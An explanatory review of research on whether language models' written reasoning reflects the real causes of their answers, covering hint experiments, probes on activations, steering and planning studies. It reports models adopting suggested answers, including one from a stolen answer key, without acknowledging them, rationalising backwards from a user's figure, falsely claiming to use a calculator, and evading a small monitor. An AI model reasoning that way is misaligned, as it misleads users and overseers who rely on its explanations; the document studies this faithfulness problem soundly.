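A false explanation can also predict decisions well if the stated reason and the real cause tend to occur together. Suppose a hiring model rejects applicants for being young, but the stated reason is lack of experience. Most young applicants have little experience, so an employer who believes the explanation will predict most of the model's decisions correctly. Decisions about older applicants who have just entered the profession would reveal the real cause. The study takes its second questions from real records, which keeps them realistic, but cases that separate the stated reason from the real cause may be rare in such data.

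A true explanation can also fail to improve predictions. If a model saves five people instead of one and gives saving more lives as its reason, the predictor had probably already assumed that reason, so the predictions would not improve.

To test the hiring model's stated reason, the employer would have to change only the applicant's experience, then only the applicant's age. The GPT-5.2 dilemma comes close to such a test. The principle of not taking active measures applied equally well after the swap, yet the choice reversed, so the principle can't have settled both decisions. A preference for saving women could explain the reversal, but so could chance, because the researchers took only one answer to each version and the model may have been nearly undecided.

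## Arguing for a suggested answer

In the *paired-prompt test*, an experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again in a fresh context with a hint that favours one of the answers. The hint changes one feature of the question, much like the swap of men and women in the GPT-5.2 dilemma. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

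An employer could submit the same two résumés with and without the remark that applicant B is a friend's daughter, and see whether the model's choice changes.

The test comes from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed the models worked examples with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always A. In another, they suggested an answer in the prompt. The models chose the favoured answer more often, and wrote reasons for it that did not mention the pattern or the suggestion.

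### How often reasoning models mention the hint

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which gives the models more room to mention a hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study, the researchers used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a user's tentative guess and a claim of unauthorised access to the answer. When the tested model gave the suggested answer, another model checked its chain of thought for a reference to the hint. Where the hint seemed to have influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The summary adds that the test was simpler than many real tasks, because a model could repeat the hint without any reasoning.

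*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Excluding one kind of hint that only rearranged the options, the models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

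Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found a rate of 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found for the same model. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader criterion, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime. The two studies therefore don't show that models have become more open about hints since 2025.

The scoring method matters just as much. The main figures come from using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's second method searched the text for telltale phrases and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three model judges.

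| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

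The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because some reasoning mentions the professor without clearly relying on him. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence may not. By the judge's figures, models disclosed social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. Young had predicted that models would disclose overt hints more often than subtle ones, and considers the prediction partly supported because the claim about an earlier answer had the lowest disclosure rate. But Young had listed that claim among the overt hints, so this result counts against the prediction.

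Models also mentioned the hint much less often in the reply meant for the user. A keyword search found references to it in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a brief reply can leave out the hint along with nearly everything else. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only the reply won't learn about the hint.

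### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the influence of hints in models' activations. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering academic subjects, algebra, school science and common sense. For each question, they recorded the model's answer without a hint, then ran a version hinting at each option.

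They used three types of hint. A *sycophancy* hint attributes the answer to an expert, and a *metadata* hint puts it in a tag that labels it as correct. A *consistency* hint places the answer in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer.

They sorted the responses into three classes. A response is *motivated* if the model switches to the suggested answer, *resistant* if it keeps its original answer despite the hint, and *aligned* if the hint matches its original answer. Occasionally a model switched to a different option that the hint had not suggested.

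One science question shows how the classes differ. Qwen3-8B answered A without a hint, but when a tag named B as correct, it answered B and argued for B without mentioning the tag. The study prints only this motivated case, so the other two rows of the table are invented examples.

| Answer named by the hint | Model's answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Aligned |
| B | B | Motivated |
| C | A | Resistant |

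The resistant response is easy to recognise in the hinted conversations because the answer differs from the hint. The aligned and motivated responses are harder to tell apart because in both, the model argues for the hinted option and chooses it. Only the model's answer to the unhinted question shows that it would have chosen A anyway but would not have chosen B.

The models switched to the suggested answer most often on common-sense questions and least often on algebra, where a calculation can show that the answer is wrong. Consistency hints produced the most switches and metadata hints the fewest. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model tends to keep an answer presented as its own. But a model may also take a request to explain an answer as a request to defend it. Young's version of the consistency hint, which only claimed that the model had given the answer in an earlier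 conversation, was one of the least effective hints.

### Detecting a motivated answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared two ways of detecting motivated responses. The first used GPT-5-nano as a *monitor*, which read the hinted prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and judged whether the tested model would have answered differently without the hint. The second used a probe trained on the tested model's activations. They removed responses to the sycophancy and metadata hints that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that neither method could rely on explicit mentions of the hint.

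They measured success by the *AUC*, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another class. Guessing gives 50%.

With activations from the end of the reasoning, the probe separated motivated from aligned responses much better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and somewhat better for Llama. In the science question, the monitor classified the answer B as not motivated by the hint, while the probe gave the response a score of 0.954 for being motivated. With activations from before the model had written any reasoning, the probe still did about as well as the monitor did with the full text.

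The comparison favours the probe, which had learned from thousands of labelled responses to the same type of question and hint. The monitor was a small general-purpose model that had only instructions. The results therefore don't show that a stronger or specially trained monitor would miss the same cases.

In a harder test that included resistant responses, the probe had to predict, before the reasoning began, whether the model would switch. Its AUC was between 65 and 82%, well above chance, but an employer who acted on every warning would still get many false alarms or miss many switches.

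The probes could succeed even if the model had not yet settled on its answer when they read its activations. A probe could separate motivated from aligned responses by detecting only whether the hint clashes with the model's own leaning, and the activations could reflect this clash before the model has settled on whether to follow the hint. A probe that predicts a switch might be detecting that the model is unsure of its answer and therefore easy to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin write that it is still unknown which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

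### The hint's trace through the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. In one example, Qwen answered academic questions that came with an expert's suggestion. At the start of the reasoning, a probe on one of the middle layers identified the suggested option 99% of the time. Its accuracy fell towards the middle to close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, then rose again to 95% near the end.

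They take this as a sign that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Probes at the end of the reasoning could still identify the suggested option when the model had rejected it, so the late rise doesn't just reflect the model's final choice. Across all conditions, the probes did so at least 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, but less often for Llama.

The hint could still have mattered in the middle, despite the low accuracy there. Its words stayed in the context, so the model could use them at any point, and the hint could already have shaped the early steps that later ones built on. Still, a late return to the hint would fit the 2023 observation that the crucial error towards a biased answer often came near the end of the explanation.

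In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found traces of a hint with another method, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make most likely. They applied it to reasoning that never mentioned the professor who had suggested an answer, and still found words such as "professor" in the activations, often near the word "answer" and at turns such as "however". These words also appeared at the start of numbered steps, which suggests that the hint may have influenced how the model organised its argument. The method shows where a concept appears, but not whether it affected what the model wrote next.

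### Defending contradictory answers

A model may also argue for an answer that nobody suggested. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports this when the same comparison is asked in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents and answered no again, although its earlier reasoning implied yes.

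The model did this repeatedly, answering no in 99% of 200 attempts at the first question and 63% of 200 attempts at the second. Each argument seems plausible on its own, but the model applied a standard to one question that it had ignored in the other. In other pairs, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates so that both comparisons gave the same answer.

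The researchers tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 pairs of questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of pairs that met their criteria for unfaithfulness, at 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget, had only two such pairs (0.04%). Giving Claude a much larger budget slightly raised its rate. It invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

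These rates aren't comparable with the far higher share of hints that Chen and colleagues' models left unmentioned. Chen and colleagues counted omissions only among cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas these percentages are shares of all pairs, most of which the models handled without difficulty. The criteria also leave out occasional contradictions. When the researchers collected more responses from eight of the models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

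### Working backwards from a result

In both kinds of experiment, researchers infer a bias by comparing answers. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic instead traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a step of its reasoning. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, and the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, the answer the user had suggested. The researchers mapped which internal features had influenced the 0.8 and found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 because the next step would multiply by 5. To check this, they suppressed the features for "4", "5" and division by 5, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to arrive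 at the new one.

When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, the map showed the model calculating the root, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When the problem contained the cosine and the user suggested no answer, the model claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and seems to have guessed.

The cosine example is the clearest case here of a conclusion that came before its supporting step. However, the researchers chose the problem with an idea of what they would find, and they describe it as somewhat artificial. Their method also can't explain why the model used the user's figure.

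Training can lead a model to favour a conclusion, just as a prompt can. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that rewards that conflict with a model's stated principles can lead it to justify setting those principles aside. They add that a chain of thought could record this reasoning faithfully and still mislead a reader, because the reasoning itself is biased.

### Using a hint and hiding it

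There may be nothing wrong with following a hint. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and equally likely to name any of the wrong options otherwise, then suggests B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) = 0.84

so the model should switch from A to B. An honest explanation would be that it leaned towards A but trusted the expert. The model is at fault only if it presents B as the result of its own analysis. A hint taken from a stolen answer key is different, because there the model may be wrong to use it at all.

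Models may also omit a hint because using it was unremarkable. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The employer would still need to know that the friend's remark affected the decision, even if using it was unremarkable.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that doesn't mention the hint may be merely incomplete. No explanation can include everything that influenced an answer, and what it does include may be accurate. They asked models the same question many times and measured how often at least one explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's suggestion, the rate for Gemma-3-4B was close to 90% with 16 attempts, while the rate for two other small models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a data tag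 or a pattern of black squares.

The result for Gemma is less reassuring than it looks, because a user normally sees only one explanation. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 attempts would do so about 89% of the time. A lack of space also doesn't seem to explain the omissions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, since Young notes that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

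A changed answer also doesn't show that the conclusion came before the explanation. Some answers change by accident, because any alteration to a prompt can switch the model's answer when two options are almost equally likely. In Young's experiment, moving the suggested answer to the first position, with no added text, produced 186 switches to it. If as many accidental switches occurred when the prompt mentioned an earlier answer, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in that group, and in those cases there would have been no influence for the explanation to mention. This is only a rough estimate, because position itself may have caused some of the 186 switches. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would give a better one.

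Even when the hint caused the switch, it could have worked in two ways. It could have pushed the model straight to B, with reasoning that made no difference, or it could have changed the reasoning, which then led to B. Zaman and Srivastava separated these effects by exchanging the chains of thought. Let c be the reasoning a model writes without the hint and c* the reasoning it writes with the hint. The two effects on the probability of B are

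direct effect = P(B | hint, c) − P(B | no hint, c)

indirect effect = P(B | no hint, c*) − P(B | no hint, c)

In an invented example, the model gives B a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability from 10% to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving the hint out but supplying the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 10% to 60%, an indirect effect of 50 points.

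Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's suggestion in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, although they had selected reasoning that didn't mention the professor. Their selection was imperfect, since only 36% of the explanations that their model judge flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and the judge missed 69% of those that did. The direct effect was usually larger when a data tag revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares.

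They conclude that such reasoning isn't purely post hoc. That is right if it means that the text affects the answer and so constrains it. But a text can do this even if the model wrote it to fit an answer it already favoured. If c* ends with the claim that B is the best option, it will push any reader towards B, including the same model without the hint. In the cosine problem, the model's working was a rationalisation because it derived the 0.8 from the answer 4, but the written 0.8 still constrained the answer, since multiplying it by 5 gives 4.

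An experimenter can investigate when the model reached its conclusion by interrupting its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts off the reasoning after each sentence and asks for an answer. If the model in the science question answered B after the first sentence and after every later one, it had probably settled on B early. If it answered A until a late sentence misstated a fact in favour of B, the hint would have worked by distorting the reasoning. The paired-prompt test would class both runs as motivated, because both would end with B and neither would mention the tag.

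## Decisions already present before the reasoning is written

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the test that interrupts a model's reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in July 2023. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning, and paraphrased it to check whether its exact wording carried hidden information. For the paraphrase test, they reworded the beginning of a chain of thought and had the model continue from there. If the wording had carried hidden information, the model would have had to start again. On most tasks, the more of its reasoning the model received in paraphrase, the more often it reached its original answer, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to have been enough.

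The models' answers depended heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and only slightly in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. That comparison covers models from 2023, and newer models may differ.

If an answer survives this kind of tampering, the model could do without the text, but the test doesn't show when it settled on the answer. A hiring model might have favoured applicant A from the moment it read the résumés, or it might have compared the two applicants only when the experimenter cut off its reasoning and demanded an answer. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell these cases apart.

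### Reading an answer before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a description, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They recorded the activations at that final colon, after the model had read the question but before it had written anything.

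They built a probe for each model and task from 500 questions. They noted whether the model went on to answer yes or no, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction that points from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". For each of 500 new questions, the probe measures how closely the activations, x, line up with this direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

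score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 3) before a "no". Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, −2). A question that produces (2.5, 0.5) scores 4 / (√6.5 × √8) = 0.55, which leans towards "yes". A point halfway between the averages scores 0.

The table gives the range across the five models. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For the other two columns, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers per model and task. They replaced the reasoning either with three dots or with a version that GPT-5 had edited slightly to imply the opposite answer, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

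| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probe seems to predict the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B got 87% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 1.000. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contained an anachronism would have scored about 0.87, assuming the model missed anachronisms as often as it reported ones that weren't there.

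Even so, the probe may not have found a decision. One of the questions describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model that has detected that the phone doesn't belong in the Second World War has nearly everything it needs to answer. If it then writes that iPhones did not exist at the time, it has given the real reason, even though the answer was available beforehand. Cox and colleagues think the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", from which the answer follows.

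They take the lower scores on logical deduction as a sign that models work out these answers while they reason. This fits Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy on the task rose from 65% without reasoning to 90% with it. It fits Gemma 2 2B less well. That model's accuracy was 62% with or without reasoning, and dots changed only 2% of its answers, so it evidently didn't need its reasoning. But the probe's AUC was only 0.69, so either the probe missed information that was present at the colon, or the model worked out the answer when it had to give one.

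For anachronisms, the models could nearly always reach their answer without reasoning, yet a misleading chain of thought overturned more than half of those answers. Written reasoning can therefore change a model's answer even when the model already leaned towards a different one.

### Steering and invented premises

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt:

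x′ = x + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is towards yes or no. A strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which would change half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore compared the probe direction w with random directions of the same length, and w changed more answers for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, which random directions disturbed less.

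Some of the steered models wrote false facts that supported the new answer. In an example about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly, while the steered model wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. Other models kept their premises but gave answers that contradicted them. When Gemma 2 2B had to judge a statement that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, it wrote that they were the cheapest, then concluded that the statement was implausible.

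Coherent inventions like the one about Messi were a minority. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 changed answers. The reasoning had false premises that supported the conclusion in 47 cases and true premises that did not support it in 40. GPT-5-mini classed five cases as sound, although the answers were wrong. In the other 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. This incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from general damage to the steered model's reasoning. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since GPT-5-mini repeated only 81.5% of them on a second pass.

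Cox and colleagues argue that false premises chosen to fit a conclusion are a sign that the conclusion came first. But steering could also have changed how the model understood the question. If it made the sentence about Messi seem plausible, the model might have written that he plays basketball and then reasoned correctly from that mistake, in which case the written premise would have led to the answer. The researchers reply that in cases like the limes, the answer changed although the reasoning did not. However, they were still steering when the model wrote its answer, so they may only have pushed it towards the word "no". They acknowledge this and leave open whether they altered an earlier commitment. Stopping the steering just before the answer would be a better test.

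They also tried GPT-OSS 20B, which its developer trained to reason before answering. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even on that task, steering along the probe direction had a negligible effect compared with steering along random directions. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on their written reasoning. The evidence that an early answer drives the final one therefore comes from fairly small models without such training, on questions with only two answers.

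### When the preference settles

An experimenter can also see how a decision develops by interrupting the reasoning repeatedly and recording the probability of each option each time. An answer obtained this way is called a *forced answer*.

Suppose an experimenter checks a hiring model seven times and finds that it prefers applicants A, B, A, B, B, B and B. Its *commitment* comes at the fourth check, the earliest point after which the preference never changes again. Its *announcement* comes when the text names B as the choice, which might not happen until just before the seventh check. In symbols, if â(k) is the preferred option at check k, then

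commitment = the smallest k for which â(j) = â(k) at every later check j

An experimenter can identify this point only in retrospect. The model also preferred B at the second check, and nothing then showed that the preference would be temporary.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why letting the model finish its reasoning from each point would not work as a substitute. A model that always writes its most probable next token will continue identically from any point in its own text, so it would appear to have been committed from the first word.

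In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to study GPT-OSS 20B as an agent. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a small grid written out as text. Before each move, it reasoned about whether to go up, down, left or right. The researchers checked its preference at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions.

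The model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 by the final quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 of the decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that announced the move. The preference had settled before this sentence in all but one of these cases, by a median of 523 tokens.

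The lead is partly due to how Okcu and colleagues defined an announcement. A sentence counted only if it stated a conclusion and named the final move, and if no later sentence mentioned a different move. If the model wrote "I'll go left" and then mentioned that a wall blocked the way right, the first sentence wouldn't count. The model had also usually begun to discuss possible moves before its preference settled. Only 37% of its preferences settled before it first mentioned any move as a candidate.

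Some early commitments may have reflected little more than a general preference for "right". In the decisions where the model eventually went right, it gave "right" a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. The corresponding figure for "up" and "down" was 0.14. Preferences for "right" also settled earliest. The six changes of preference are better evidence that the model did not write the reasoning as a whole to defend a choice made at the start.

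A settled preference also doesn't mean the rest of the text is padding. Before the model committed, 68% of its sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on the problem. The later work could be checking or justification, and the categories can't distinguish the two. GPT-OSS 20B assigned these categories itself.

Okcu and colleagues found that text could still redirect the model at a late stage. They added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, then forced an answer. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the model switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. But the model had to answer immediately after the added sentence, and it might have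 rejected the suggestion if it could have kept reasoning.

### A decision that appears late

In another experiment, the decision was barely detectable before the reasoning began. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B conversations between several people. The model had to decide whether to speak up, for instance to correct a mistaken deadline, or stay silent.

They trained probes to predict this decision from the activations, and compared them with a classifier that had only the text of the conversation.

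| | Probe on activations | Classifier with only the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| After reasoning | 0.976 | – |
| Model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The figures are AUCs. Before reasoning, the probe did hardly better than the classifier, and the margins of error overlap. The probe stayed near that level through most of the reasoning and improved sharply at the end. The last row suggests the method would have found an early decision if there had been one, because it found one in a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to decide immediately. Cox and colleagues' main results don't compare their probes with a classifier of this kind, so it is harder to tell how much of the probes' success came from obvious clues in the questions.

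Mendi and Bent point out a less interesting explanation for the final rise. By the end, the model has written its reasoning, and the probe may be recovering the decision from that text. If the model has just written that the group needs correcting, its activations will reflect this, so a late probe can't show that the decision existed independently of the words.

Mendi and Bent therefore also altered the reasoning. Cutting it short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without reasoning, this model spoke up at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and any disruption to the reasoning pushed it towards that default. The changed decisions alone therefore don't show that the model depended on what the reasoning said. Keeping the first half of the reasoning brought its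 decisions closer to the normal ones than filler did, so the content mattered, but only modestly.

The same default would distort forced answers. If an experimenter interrupted Qwen3-8B early in this task, it would probably answer "speak" regardless of what it would have concluded later. A forced answer shows what a model would do if it had to stop reasoning at that point, which may differ from what it is inclined to do when allowed to continue.

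Mendi and Bent tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning by giving it a 30% larger reward for a correct decision when completing the reasoning changed the decision it would have made partway through. The model's dependence on the content of its reasoning didn't measurably increase. They suspect the model could earn the larger reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever that text contained.

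These experiments may have produced different results because some questions need working out and others don't. A model can notice that an iPhone doesn't belong in 1945 as it reads the sentence, but it may need several steps to find a route through a locked door. Training also matters, since Qwen3-8B decided late in its reasoning mode but decided immediately once it was fine-tuned. An employer can't assume that a screening model has or hasn't reached a decision before it starts to write.

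A gap between commitment and announcement also doesn't mean that the reasoning is a rationalisation. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B add four numbers and state, on the last of five lines, whether the sum was even. Its preference settled an average of 17 tokens before the answer became readable in the text. In another task, where it had to say which of two sums was larger, the gap was 31 tokens. A person who has just added up the numbers also knows the answer shortly before saying it. Reasoning is suspect when the preference settles before the model has done the work that supposedly supports the answer, and the gap alone doesn't show this.

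### Plans the model never states

A model can also prepare for something it will write later without mentioning it. The Anthropic researchers who traced the cosine problem in 2025 found an example in poetry. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

Before the model wrote the first word of the second line in a rhyming couplet, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes. It had not waited until most of the line was written to look for one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. When they injected "green", the model wrote a line that ended with "green", although it didn't fit the rhyme.

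Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outsiders cannot examine. They developed a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the difference between the average activations at the ends of lines with different rhymes, much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". They then added this difference to the activations at a single token at the end of the first line.

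Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing." When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light." In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the expected one without steering.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether models choose the words in the middle of a line to suit its final rhyme. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models restored a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, although nothing in the remaining text indicated that it came from a poem. The researchers found a similar effect in question answering. When they steered a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", it was more likely to write "a" than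 "an" before the noun.

For most models, the steering worked well only on the last word of the first line, so it may have changed the model's record of the word it had to rhyme with, rather than any plan for the next line. Even then, the earlier words of the second line changed, so the model must have used that record before it reached the end of the line. For Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering also worked at the line break, which is closer to the result for Haiku.

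*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* used a stricter standard and reported that Gemma-2-2B plans in some tasks and improvises in others. An internal feature counts as part of a plan only if it points towards a particular later word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes something in between, and removes the later word. When Gemma-2-2B continued the couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," none of its features met this standard. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

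The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by the second value. A feature for the "1" that selects the second value was already active when the model wrote a comma partway through the command. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

This result may be compatible with Maar and colleagues' claim that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes, despite the apparent conflict. Maar and colleagues tested for a rhyming sound across thousands of couplets, while the stricter test was for a particular word in one. A model could prepare for a sound and pick the word at the last moment. Gemma-2-2B did have active features for sounds such as "et", which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

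Unstated plans can also cover actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS 20B navigate grids and used probes on its activations to predict its next several moves. Activations from before the reasoning held more information about later moves than those from after it, which mainly encoded the next move. However, the model may not have planned those moves. If the activations encode the agent's position and the goal's location, a flexible enough probe could compute a route itself.

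A model's activations can represent one subject while it writes about another. Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and their activations represented the word as they wrote. When he told them *not* to think about the word, the representation was weaker but still above its normal level. An agent could therefore, in principle, state one plan while its activations represent another.

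### What internal evidence adds to a plan-first test

If a model's behaviour in a plan-first test matches its stated plan even when the plan is hidden from it, the match suggests that something else caused both, but the test doesn't identify that cause. Evidence from the model's activations could show whether the cause was present before the model wrote the plan, and whether altering it changes both the plan and the behaviour.

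Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. In three of Okcu and colleagues' examples, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also found that activations from just before a forced answer predicted fairly well how decisive the model was. Yet adding a direction associated with a particular move to the activations produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. The comparison isn't exact, because they predicted the *strength* of the preference but tried to change *which* move the model preferred. They also caution that other interventions might have worked. Still, decoding "experience first" from a hiring model's activations would not prove that the model chooses by experience.

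Successful steering has the opposite weakness, because the model may not have been using the direction beforehand. Haiku had no plan to end its line with "green", but the injected concept still determined the ending. To show that a direction represents the model's own plan, researchers need to find it active in ordinary use and show that suppressing it changes what the model writes next, as the "rabbit" experiment did.

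A model may also fail to report information that researchers can find in its activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and asked the model whether anything had changed. It gave the same answer in every scorable trial. But its stated confidence was lower after real interventions than after sham ones, and distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.647. Asking a model how confident it is in its plan might therefore reveal something the plan leaves out, though nobody seems to have tested this.

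*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out conditions that researchers could apply to plans. A report about an internal state must be accurate, and changing the state must change the report. The influence must also be internal, so a model that notices something odd in its own earlier text doesn't qualify. The study tested whether models could detect and locate a disturbance in their activations, not whether they could state how they will choose between two methods. Singh and colleagues note that the experiment with randomly weighted preferences, in which models reported how much weight they gave to ceiling height, concerns stable traits, not the computation behind a single answer.

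None of these studies compares a task-blind plan with an internal state, and no later work appears to have done so by October 2026, though such a study may exist. The closest is probably the work of Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, who looked for a direction that controls both what models say about risk and how they play. They used questionnaires instead of plans, and mostly found separate directions for statements and behaviour.

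A direct test could use the invented scheduling problems, which a model can solve by method A or method B. The experimenter would train a probe on runs without a plan to predict which method the model will use. Applying the probe just before the model writes a task-blind plan would show whether it predicts both the plan and the method the model later chooses in a fresh context. The experimenter would then steer the model towards method B while it writes the plan, and apply the same steering in a separate conversation while it solves the problem. If both the plan and the choice changed to B, they would plausibly share an internal cause.

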